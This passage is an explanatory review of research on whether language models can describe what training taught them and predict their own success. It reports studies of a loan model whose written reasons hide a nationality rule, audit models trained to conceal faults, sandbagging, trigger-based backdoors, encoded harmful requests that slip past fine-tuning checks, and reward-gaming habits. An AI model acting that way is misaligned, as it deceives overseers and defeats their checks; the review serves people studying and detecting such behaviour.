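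Learning from images can change how a model handles text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied ten vision-language models alongside matching text-only ones. They identified a pattern of internal activity that image training had introduced or strengthened. Removing it while the models worked on text-only problems affected their performance on tasks such as mental rotation and paper folding. Image training may only have replaced one way of solving these tasks with another, so a model that relies on the pattern isn't necessarily better at them than before.

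## Whether models can describe what training taught them

The grid models in the previous section could use a skill on written puzzles but not on drawn ones. A similar gap can occur within text, where a model may reliably follow a habit it learned in training without being able to describe it.

The basic experiment resembles the nearest-shape test in the first section. Researchers train a habit with examples that never name it, then ask the model about it in a new conversation. For example, every training question might offer a choice between a certain $50 and an even chance of $120, with the gamble always the approved answer. The researchers then test whether the model can report that it takes risks, even though nothing in the training called the gamble risky.

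*Tell me about yourself* (Betley and colleagues, 2025), which the researcher cited in the LessWrong exchange, found that models could sometimes describe habits they had learned in training. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of the experiments with models from Google and Alibaba in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). One model learned to gamble, another learned to write insecure code, and the others learned a game called Make Me Say, in which the model tries to get the user to say a secret word. The model wins only if it never says the word itself and the user doesn't guess what it is doing.

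| Trained behaviour | One of the questions | Answers that fitted the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing gambles | "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | "Do you write secure or insecure code?" | 82% |
| Making the user say "ring" | Which of ten words do you want the user to say? | 72% |
| Making the user say "spring" | As above, with other words | 68% |

The first two results are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they appear. A question that offers "risk" and "safety" resembles the choices in training, so the model may pick the word "risk" for the same reason that it picks the gamble. Asking the model whether some other person prefers risk would help to test this, because a model that answered "risk" for everybody would not be describing itself. The word game is a harder test, because some of its questions offered no list of options and asked for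 a dictionary definition of the word or a film title that contains it.

### Facts that no single example contains

A year earlier, Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, had shown that models can state a fact that is only implicit in their training data. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and five cities whose names were hidden behind labels like "City 50337". The hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Each known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden city it was paired with, so the model couldn't just name a close neighbour.

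One distance puts the hidden city somewhere on a circle, and several together fix its position. The model saw about 5,000 examples for each place, one at a time. When asked afterwards which city the code name stood for, it answered correctly 56 per cent of the time. It could also use the answer to choose a typical food of the place over foods from neighbouring countries, giving the right food an average probability of 57 per cent.

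Other tasks tested whether the model could combine many weak clues. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were trained on the results of single coin flips, then asked how biased each coin was. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90 per cent confidence whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. The models' direct answers were often wrong, but the probabilities they gave to the two options correctly identified the coin for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4.

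The models could also write definitions of functions they had seen only as pairs of inputs and outputs. They correctly defined most simple functions, even unusual ones such as x + 883, but struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition. To rule out lucky guesses, Treutlein and colleagues compared the probability that a model gave the right definition when asked about a function with the probability that it gave the same definition when asked about a different one.

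Most of these answers describe a city, a coin or a function, not the model itself. In one task closer to a self-report, the model learned to apply one of two unnamed functions, such as x − 1 and 3x, and then had to identify the functions it had been using. It learned the task almost perfectly but was poor at identifying the functions, though still better than chance. A name like "City 50337" may give the model something to associate with what it learns, and a habit usually has no name.

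Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the training examples into GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, and the answers were worse on every task. This suggests that the fine-tuned models had probably combined the clues in the examples during training, rather than recalling the examples and working out the answer when asked.

### Reasons that leave out the deciding fact

The loan study, *Do models say what they learn*, was much less encouraging. A 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 wrote its reasoning before deciding on each $5,000 loan and earned most of its reward for approving Canadians and rejecting Americans. On 2,000 new applications, it followed this rule about 99.5 per cent of the time and never gave nationality as a reason. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9 per cent of its answers, almost the same share as before training, usually in a summary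 of the application.

In one pair of loan applications, only the applicant's nationality differs. Both describe a 65-year-old male administrator with a bachelor's degree who earns $63,265 a year and spends $64,355. The model described the Canadian's loan as small compared with his income and his $1,090 shortfall as a minor concern. It described the same loan as a significant part of the American's income, and added that he might soon retire and could struggle to repay.

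These answers are misleading because the model applies its stated reasons differently to people in the same position. Someone who read only one of them would find it reasonable and couldn't detect the inconsistency.

The written reasons still affected the decision. The researchers took 1,200 answers that didn't mention nationality, kept the reasoning and switched the nationality in the application. About 85 per cent of the recommendations stayed the same, so the model mostly followed the existing reasoning. When the researchers let it add to that reasoning, the figure fell to 75 per cent. Nationality apparently influenced which arguments the model wrote, and those arguments largely determined its recommendation.

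A plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning can't reinforce a kind of answer the model never produces. The original model had probably learned not to justify a loan decision by nationality, so there were no such answers to reward. Tests with other rules fit this explanation. After training, the model named the relevant fact somewhat more often if naming it had tended to go with the right recommendation before training, and less often if the two had tended not to go together.

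An explanation can name the right fact and still not be honest. One model learned to approve people who spend more than they earn. It often cited income and expenses, but described a $90 surplus as leaving little room for more debt and a $940 deficit as not significant. Another language model judged the explanations one at a time, so it could credit the first model with naming the deciding factor even though that model had the rule backwards.

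These results don't contradict those of Betley and colleagues, because the researchers examined only the reasons the model wrote before each decision. They didn't ask it in a separate conversation which applicants it favoured. If they had, it might have answered correctly, just as a person may admit to a general bias but never cite it in a particular case. The study also covers only one fairly small model, and the researchers call it preliminary.

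### Did the model already have the concept?

A LessWrong commenter suspected that fine-tuning a model to write unsafe code only switches on a signal the model already has words for. Later studies of the internals of such models largely support this for simple traits.

Much of the evidence comes from *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that researchers train while the original model stays frozen. For one layer of the network, Bozoukov and colleagues write the effect of an adapter as

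$$h=\left(W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA\right)x$$

The frozen weights $W$ and the trained weights $B$ and $A$ turn the input $x$ into the output $h$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adapter. The *rank* $r$ limits how varied the adapter's effects can be. At rank 1, $A$ is a single row of numbers and $B$ a single column, so $Ax$ is just one number. If $B$ is (2, −1) and $\alpha$ is 1, the adapter adds (6, −3) to the output when $Ax$ is 3, and (1, −0.5) when $Ax$ is 0.5. A rank-1 adapter can only add or subtract multiples of $B$.

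Bozoukov and colleagues found that a rank-1 adapter in a single layer was enough for models to report what they had learned. The models gave fitting answers 100 per cent of the time for gambling, 85 per cent for insecure code, and 66 and 56 per cent for the two secret words in the word game. A larger adapter clearly improved the results only for the word game.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found the same simplicity in rank-64 adapters, which can add something quite different for each input. They recorded what each adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For risky choices, hidden cities and functions, nearly all of these additions lay along a single line. The adapter had in effect become a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers that pushes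 the model towards one idea whatever the text is about.

For a model trained to make safe choices, the words closest to this vector included "cautious", "lowering" and the Chinese for "reduce", along with the unrelated word "clarinet". Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents the general idea and uses it for many purposes, and that fine-tuning pushes the model towards this representation, which changes both its choices and how it describes itself.

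Bozoukov and colleagues also looked for a general signal for self-description and found none. The vectors for gambling and for insecure code were almost unrelated. When they used the gambling vectors while asking about code, only 18 to 22 per cent of the answers fitted the code behaviour, and only 10 to 11 per cent fitted the gambling behaviour in the reverse test. These low rates also show that the earlier answers depended on the particular behaviour and not just on the wording of the questions.

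A report with such a simple cause can still be true and useful to a developer. But the explanation suggests that models will be worse at reporting behaviours that they don't already have a concept for.

Some of the evidence fits the commenter's version less well. GPT-3.5 is unlikely to have had a dedicated signal for x + 883 before fine-tuning, though it certainly had concepts for addition and for numbers, and may have combined them. In the task with hidden cities, Wang and colleagues calculated the obvious vector, the difference between the model's representation of "London" and that of the code name. The vectors learned in training were very different from it, and also differed between training runs. So there are many ways to make a model treat a code name as London, and fine-tuning doesn't have to activate one particular signal.

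Habits that depend on a trigger are harder for models to report. Wang and colleagues trained a model to take risks only when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. The model learned this almost perfectly, but when they asked whether its behaviour depended on such a phrase, it did worse than the original model. Betley and colleagues had reported better results on this task, so the failure may not be general. If it is general, it could matter for the loan model, whose rule also depends on a detail of the input and so can't be described as a constant push towards "approve" or "reject".

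### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

A model can describe itself correctly without any special knowledge of itself. The 2024 version of *Looking Inward* gives the example of a model that correctly says it is bad at three-digit multiplication. If its training included many corrections of its multiplication, another model could read the same corrections and reach the same conclusion. By the paper's definition, the statement would be evidence of *introspection* only if the training data didn't imply it.

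Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, tested this by asking models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second letter. If a model would continue a list of countries with "Togo", it should answer "o". The researchers then gave it the list in a separate conversation to check. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

Binder and colleagues trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then tested how well it predicted its behaviour on new kinds of prompts. Before this training, the models did little better than always giving the most common answer. The researchers also trained a second model on the first model's examples. If the examples were all that mattered, the second model should have predicted the first about as well as the first predicted itself.

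| Model to predict | Predicts itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (by GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (by Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model was better at predicting itself, so the difference can't be due to one being more capable in general. GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points. Giving GPT-4o more than 10,000 examples of Llama's behaviour made little further difference.

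The models also learned something about how variable their answers were, although the training examples showed only their most likely ones. Suppose a model names a cat 60 per cent of the time, a bear 30 per cent and a bat 10 per cent. It should predict that the second letter of its answer will be "a" 70 per cent of the time and "e" 30 per cent. In a test of this kind, Llama's average error fell from 23.0 points to 8.7 after training on its own behaviour, but only to 21.3 after training on the other model's behaviour.

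Binder and colleagues suggest that the model runs through the first step of its answer internally and then reads off the letter. This would be useful knowledge, but quite different from knowing a rule. A loan model could use the same method to predict correctly that it would approve one applicant and reject another, without knowing that nationality made the difference.

The ability was also limited. Models could not reliably predict the third word of their own reply, or the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also failed to detect whether their answers leaned towards a particular opinion, which is closer to what a developer would want to know. Training models to predict their own behaviour did not consistently improve their results on other tests of self-knowledge, except for one that closely resembled the training.

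*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) questions even the positive result. Llama and GPT-4o may predict each other poorly simply because they differ in so many ways. A better comparison would use two nearly identical models. If one model's statements about itself describe the other just as well, they don't show that it has special access to its own workings.

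They applied this standard to 21 open models with no extra training. For a pair of sentences such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here", they first measured the model's preference directly:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}}=\log P(S_1)-\log P(S_2)$$

If the model gives the correct sentence four times the probability of the other, the log ratio of the two probabilities is log 4, or 1.39. The researchers then asked the model which sentence was better English and compared the probabilities of its two possible answers in the same way. If a model has access to its own preferences, its answers should follow them closely across many pairs, and more closely than they follow the preferences of a very similar model.

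Song and colleagues ran this test on 294 pairs of sentences on which the models disagreed. The models were good at judging grammar by either method, but the two methods agreed only weakly, with a correlation of at most 0.25 even within the same model. A model's answers matched its own preferences no better than they matched the preferences of a version that differed only in its random starting weights. The same was true when models had to choose the likelier next word, even though language models work by assigning probabilities to words. This result also held for nonsense sentences with no correct answer.

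The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Song and colleagues tested models that had not been trained to predict their own behavior, and the models in *Looking Inward* also did badly before such training. It is still unclear whether the training gives a model access to itself or only exploits differences between two models. Training a nearly identical model on the same examples would help settle this.

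Another experiment by Binder and colleagues comes fairly close. They took a GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples contained no questions about the model itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. The old and new versions should be much more alike than GPT-4o and Llama, so general similarity between models probably doesn't explain the whole advantage. Even so, nearly two-thirds of the predictions on these prompts were wrong.

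### Training models to describe themselves

If untrained self-reports are unreliable, developers could train models to give better ones. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets out the usual arrangement. Researchers start from a model with weights $\theta_0$ and make many fine-tuned versions of it, each with a known behaviour. They then train a single adapter $A$ that makes every version describe its own behaviour when asked:

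$$\theta_i=\theta_0+\tau_i,\qquad \mathcal L(A)=-\mathbb E\left[\log p_{\theta_0+\tau_i+A}(y_i\mid q_i)\right]$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the change that fine-tuning made to version $i$, $q_i$ is the question, and $y_i$ is the correct description. If the question and the adapter are the same for every version, $\tau_i$ is the model's only source of information about which description is correct. The main test uses versions that the adapter was not trained on.

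Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made 4,760 versions of this kind. Each had a favourite topic, such as American basketball, but brought it up only when the user's message began with a secret code. They trained the adapter on all but 100 of them and asked the rest, without the code, what topic they had been trained on. A language model marked the answers out of 5. In a separate experiment, each version had trained on 100 news stories about one event, and the adapter had to supply a headline that appeared in none of them. The table gives average marks for Qwen3-4B:

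| | Hidden topic | News headline |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| Adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |

Each adapter worked very well on its own kind of change but was almost useless on the other. The topic adapter still recognised topics hidden behind a different trigger, an invisible character in the text, scoring 4.66. But when Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the three-digit code itself, it failed on all 100 test versions for each of five models.

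The researchers suggest that a trigger may be harder to report than the behaviour it sets off. They compare it to a program that scrambles each password it receives and checks the result against a stored, scrambled copy of the correct one. Anyone who reads the program can see what happens when the password is right, but would have great difficulty working out the password. This could make self-reports less useful for finding deliberately hidden behaviour, because an investigator may learn that a model can misbehave but not what triggers it.

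Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, got much broader results with larger models and more varied examples. They made nearly 700 versions of Llama 3.3 70B covering eight kinds of behaviour, including harmful advice, hidden triggers and simple rules such as always choosing the cheapest home. After the usual fine-tuning, they also trained the adapter to prefer accurate descriptions over plausible but false ones.

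The adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden faults, such as flattering users or secretly promoting a country's interests, and not to confess them. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its fault. At least one guess was right 59 per cent of the time with the adapter and 53 per cent of the time with the next best tool. When asked directly, the adapter described the fault correctly at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

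The adapter also helped with models very different from those in its training. Nine had learned to answer harmful requests written in a secret code, a way to get round the checks that companies run on fine-tuning data. In 57.8 per cent of attempts, the five most likely behaviours drawn from the adapter's answers included helping with harmful requests, though the answers didn't mention the code. Another model had odd habits that all served to get high scores from a flawed scoring system. It described 16 of 52 habits with the adapter and two without, but never the aim behind them. A developer who fixed only the habits it listed would leave their common cause in place.

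Larger models benefited more from an adapter. Across three sizes of Qwen3, the rate of correct descriptions on new versions of familiar kinds of behaviour rose from 37.7 per cent with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3 per cent with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the rate stayed below 10 per cent at every size. More varied training also helped with familiar kinds, but on AuditBench the improvement stopped after five kinds, with the 14-billion-weight model at 10 per cent.

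The adapter seems to contribute little. In the same 14-billion-weight model, a rank-1 adapter in a single layer achieved 68.9 per cent of the full adapter's performance, and even one fixed vector more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. Because that vector is the same for every version, it can't contain the answer for any of them, so the information must already be in the fine-tuned model, in a form that a small adjustment can turn into words. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) builds on the same idea by training an adapter to align a model's internal activity with the directions that correspond to particular behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that their adapters produce introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense.

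False reports are the adapter's main weakness. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to a model without any of the trained behaviours, the model often described one anyway, usually one from the adapter's training examples. The kinds of behaviour in those examples also affected what the model reported. In one comparison, including a group of harmless behaviours lowered the average rate of correct reports of harmful ones on AuditBench from 40.5 to 25.6 per cent.

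The adapter reported some form of *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can, in 33.0 per cent of answers from two models that did it and in 15.8 per cent of answers from similar models that did not. At these rates, if five in a hundred models sandbagged and a developer asked each model once, about 1.7 reports of sandbagging would be true and 15 false, so only one in ten would be right. Asking each model many times and comparing the rates would work better, if the developer knew how often a model that does not sandbag gives the same answer.

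The adapter had particular difficulty with habits the model already had when adapter training began. Shenoy and colleagues tested two faults from AuditBench, neither of which the models reported without help. When fine-tuning added the faults after the adapter had been trained, the models reported them in 22 and 26 per cent of answers. When the faults were present throughout, the models reported them in only 8 and 10 per cent. Most of what a model has learned would also be present throughout, because it comes from pretraining and the developer's own fine-tuning. *Imprint Reader* (2026) also focuses on describing what a particular weight update changed. These methods are therefore better suited to identifying the effects of a recent round of training than to getting a full account of a model's habits.

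## Whether models can predict how well they will do

A developer deciding whether to give a model a job would often need only a reliable estimate of its chance of success, not a full account of its habits. Such an estimate is also easier to check than the self-descriptions in the previous section, because the model can then attempt the job.

*Calibration* is the match between estimates and results. If a model is well calibrated, it completes about 70 per cent of the tasks to which it gives a 70 per cent chance. Suppose a model makes these five predictions:

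| Task | Predicted chance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Success |
| B | 0.9 | Failure |
| C | 0.8 | Success |
| D | 0.8 | Failure |
| E | 0.7 | Failure |

The average prediction is 0.82 and the success rate is 0.40, so the model is overconfident by 0.42. The AUROC is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success has the higher prediction, with ties counted as half. Task A's prediction equals B's and is higher than D's and E's, which gives 2.5 out of 3. Task C's is lower than B's, equal to D's and higher than E's, which gives 1.5 out of 3. The total is 4 out of 6, or 0.67, so the model ranks its tasks better than chance even though it is far too confident.

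Many studies add two other measures of error:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert\text{predicted}_m-\text{actual}_m\rvert,\qquad \text{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_i(p_i-y_i)^2$$

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the $N$ predictions into bands and averages the gap between the predicted and actual success rates in each band $m$, weighted by the number of predictions $n_m$. The *Brier score* averages the squared gap between each prediction $p_i$ and its result $y_i$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the example, the ECE is 0.42 and the Brier score is 0.40. A model that predicted 0.4 for every task would do better on both, with an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.24. But its AUROC would be 0.5, and its predictions would be useless for choosing which tasks to give it.

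### Before an attempt and after it

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced P(IK), short for "probability that I know", which is a model's estimate of whether it can answer a question correctly. The paper found that models could predict this for many questions. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel et al., 2026) extends the idea from single questions to whole tasks, such as fixing a bug through a series of edits and test runs.

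A developer can use a model's estimate of how well it will do to decide whether to start a task, and its estimate afterwards to decide whether to trust the result. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) cites two earlier studies in which many models were more overconfident after answering than before, even though they then had a finished answer to examine.

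Barkan and colleagues first asked models to predict their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks in a single attempt. The prompt warned that failing a task after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. The models wrote the code in a separate conversation. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning because a reasoning model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its prediction.

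All the Llama, GPT and Claude models tested overestimated their success rates, though most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. More capable Llama and GPT models were no better at estimating their success rates or at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to predict which tasks they would solve more accurately, as measured by AUROC, but most of them still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

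### Nine contracts at a dollar each

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues penalized overconfidence. The model played a contractor who earns $1 for working code and pays $1 for code that fails. For each contract, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result. Each run had nine contracts, and the model could see all the earlier ones.

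The tasks came from two groups, 271 that all the models could solve and 193 that none could. The researchers used every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks, which gives $2^9=512$ sequences. They adjusted the tasks slightly for two models released later. If a model accepts a share $h$ of the solvable contracts and a share $f$ of the unsolvable ones, its average profit per contract, in dollars, is

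$$\frac{h-f}{2}$$

Accepting everything earns nothing, and so does declining everything. Perfect choices would earn 50 cents per contract.

GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates or decisions over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn much more. But they hardly improved at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, since their AUROC increased only slightly.

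A model can earn more in this way if it was already ranking the tasks fairly well but accepting too many. Suppose it gives most solvable tasks a 90 per cent chance of success and most unsolvable ones 80 per cent. If it accepts anything above 70 per cent, it takes both kinds and earns little. Raising the cut-off to 85 per cent removes most of the unsolvable tasks without changing the estimates.

None of the models fully corrected its overconfidence. Even on the ninth contract, their average estimates were above the true rate of 50 per cent. But their decisions followed their estimates closely enough that a simple cut-off predicted nearly all of them. This is some evidence that the estimates are connected to how the models behave, and are not just plausible replies to a question.

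Barkan and colleagues interpret the high cut-offs as a dislike of risk. If a model required an 80 per cent chance of success before it accepted a contract, losing a dollar would have to matter four times as much to it as gaining one, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. But the models may instead have been allowing for their own inflated estimates. If jobs that a model rates at 80 per cent succeed only half the time, an 80 per cent cut-off is sensible even without a dislike of risk. The prompt also encouraged caution by telling the model that failing on an accepted contract was a sign of overconfidence. The researchers treat the stated estimates as the model's real expectations, so their calculation can't separate these explanations.

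### Confidence while the work is under way

The third experiment tested ten OpenAI and Claude models on 499 software repair tasks. On each task, a model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and after each call it estimated its chance of eventually fixing the problem. Barkan and colleagues expected the estimates to improve as the model learned more about the task.

Most models did not get better at predicting their success as they worked. Only four of the ten had a significantly higher AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates tasks a model solves from tasks it fails, after finishing the work than at the first step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they would go on to solve, which at first raised their AUROC. Later they also gained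 confidence on tasks they would fail, and their AUROC fell below its starting value. Reasoning models did no better than the others, although the researchers had expected their training to help.

Kaddour and colleagues tested newer models on 100 harder repair tasks, with an average of 107 changed lines across about four files. A separate copy of the same model made each estimate. Before the attempt, it could read the existing code but not run it. Afterwards, it reviewed the proposed fix, with either a standard prompt or an instruction to look for bugs.

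| | Actual success | Overconfidence before | After | After looking for bugs | AUROC before | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

A standard review of the finished fix was no better at picking out failures than the estimates made in advance. In one case, the model first gave a task a 45 per cent chance of success because it might not have learned the exact name of a browser setting. After reading a tidy-looking fix, it raised the estimate to 82 per cent, but the fix failed. With only 100 tasks, the differences in AUROC could be due to chance. The plausible range of AUROC for Claude's advance estimates is 0.49 to 0.78.

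Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount for good and bad fixes (0.11 and 0.12), so the extra review added no useful information. Rescaling its original estimates with a simple formula worked far better, giving an ECE of 0.01 instead of 0.30. Claude and Gemini lowered their estimates more for bad fixes, which suggests that they found some real faults, but the difference could be due to chance.

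The models also estimated their chances of success when reviewing work in progress. Claude's average estimate fell from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through to 17 per cent at three-quarters, which was below its actual success rate. The drop did not help identify failures, and if anything it was slightly larger for attempts that succeeded.

Claude Sonnet became more confident in the experiment by Barkan and colleagues, but there the model doing the work also made the estimates. Here, a second copy judged the work and was asked about signs of confusion. The models and tasks also differed, so we can't tell from the two studies which difference mattered. A developer can't safely assume that a change in confidence reflects how the work is going.

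### Recognising good work

In *Blind Spots* (October 2026), Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary found the same overconfidence in more recent models working through a computer's command line. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone. On one set of tasks, GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with publicly available weights, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the smaller Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points. On a harder set, the gaps grew to 15, 24 and 41 points because the models' estimates fell less than their success rates.

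A single estimate can be a poor guide to how well a model will do. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both put their chance of setting up secure connections to a server at 88 per cent. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

Suvarna and colleagues also had Qwen3.5-9B attempt every task 32 times, then asked Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 each to choose the best attempt. On the easier set, a random choice would succeed 42.0 per cent of the time and a perfect choice 85.0 per cent. Qwen3.5-9B's choices succeeded 54.2 per cent of the time and GLM-5.2's 64.6 per cent. So even the small model judged finished attempts better than chance, but it missed most of the possible gain.

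A model might also favour its own work. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 25 tasks. On average, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own fixes a 74 per cent chance of success and Gemini's 51 per cent. But Gemini also rated GPT's fixes higher, at 91 per cent against 72 for its own. GPT's fixes succeeded more often in the main experiment, so the higher ratings may have been partly deserved.

Both models also overestimated each other's fixes, so a preference for its own work can't explain a model's overconfidence. GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, gave Gemini's fixes an average 51 per cent chance of success, while Gemini succeeded 22 per cent of the time in the main experiment. Asking a different model to check the work therefore wouldn't be enough to remove the problem.

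### Tests without a stated probability

A model's stated confidence may partly imitate how people write about being sure, so its behavior might be clearer evidence of *metacognition*, the ability to monitor and control one's own internal states. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted a method from research on animals, which can't state a probability but can decline a test they are unsure about.

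In the *Delegate Game*, a model either answers a question itself or passes it to a teammate whose record on earlier questions it has seen. The aim is for the pair to get as many answers right as possible. Ackerman had already tested the model on the same questions and could therefore check whether it passed the ones it had got wrong to its teammate.

Some questions look hard to anyone, so a model could do fairly well without knowing anything about itself. Ackerman therefore removed the effect of surface clues such as subject, length and people's ratings of difficulty. Many models still tended to keep the questions they had answered correctly, but the highest correlation across 17 models and four sets of questions was only 0.3. It reached nearly 0.5 when Ackerman compared the models' choices with how evenly they had spread their probability over the options, instead of whether they had answered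 correctly. Newer models generally did better.

The surface clues often misled the models. For example, several delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at these. OpenAI's models tended not to delegate at all, so the results could understate how well they can predict their own limits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose score with delegation beat both its own score and its teammate's, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

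The *Second Chance Game* tests whether a model knows what it would say. The prompt tells the model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing the answer, and asks for a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out its likely answer and avoid it. In a control version, the prompt says only that the earlier answer got lost. The score is

$$\frac{c_{\text{wrong}}-c_{\text{lost}}}{1-c_{\text{lost}}}$$

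where $c$ is the share of answers that change under each prompt. If 40 per cent change when the model hears that it was wrong and 10 per cent when the answer got lost, the score is 0.3/0.9, or 0.33.

Many of the newer models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Some may have been adding randomness or picking unlikely options. Ackerman could rule out these strategies on both sets of multiple-choice questions only for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Binder and colleagues had to train models specially to predict features of their own answers, but these three showed a limited form of the ability without such training. They were not especially good at the Delegate Game, so knowing what they would answer and knowing whether it is right may be separate skills.

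### Judging a whole kind of task

Before a hospital uses a model to estimate patients' risk of diabetes, it needs to know whether the model is good at the task in general. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, gave four models descriptions of 31 prediction tasks, including diabetes and flight delays. They asked each model to rate its own skill, then compared the ratings with its results.

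The ratings from GPT-4o mini and two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, were almost useless for predicting their results. GPT-4o's ratings had some relation to its results. How widely a model's predictions varied was a better guide, since a model that gives nearly every patient the same risk probably can't tell who is ill. This spread accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in GPT-4o's results between tasks, and 27 per cent for Llama.

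Measuring the spread doesn't require the right answers, so a developer could use it to screen out unpromising tasks. Trying the model on similar tasks was less useful, evidently because a model that is good at one prediction about a group of patients isn't necessarily good at another. Ren and colleagues had GPT-4o mini predict other columns of the same tables, such as a patient's age instead of the diagnosis, and its scores varied widely within a single table. Only 19 per cent of the variation was between tables.

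Models' judgments of which tasks they can do can also be inconsistent. In *Line of Duty*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) asked five models to write tasks that they could and couldn't do, close to the limits of their abilities. Each model later received 800 of its own tasks and either answered them or said why it couldn't. At best, a model's second judgment of whether it could do a task matched its first 80 per cent of the time.

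Kale and Nadadur conclude that models misjudge their abilities in at least 20 per cent of user queries, but the experiment doesn't support this. The tasks were deliberately close to the limit of the models' abilities, unlike most user queries. Some mismatches were only about why a task was impossible, and some tasks counted as impossible because they were unethical. The researchers also didn't check whether the models' answers were correct. The results show that a model's stated limits are unstable, but not which of its two judgments was wrong.

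The models' consistency varied with the kind of limit. GPT-4o's judgments matched 88 per cent of the time on tasks that tested its expertise or computing ability, but only 64 per cent when the difficulty came from missing or confused context. Models often wrote a task that they said lacked essential information, then answered it anyway.

### Training for better estimates

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives models no reason to be honest about uncertainty, because a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that confidence matters. The model gives an answer and a probability $q$ that it is right, and receives

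$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the average reward works out as

$$\mathbb E[R]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero when $q$ equals $p$, so a model gets its highest average score by reporting its actual chance of being right. If that chance is 60 per cent, it scores 0.36 on average if it reports 60 per cent and 0.27 if it reports 90. It also can't raise its score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting that it is wrong, because $p^2$ is larger for answers that are more likely to be right.

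The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets, including maths, science and trivia:

| | ECE, familiar questions | AUROC | ECE, new kinds of question | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
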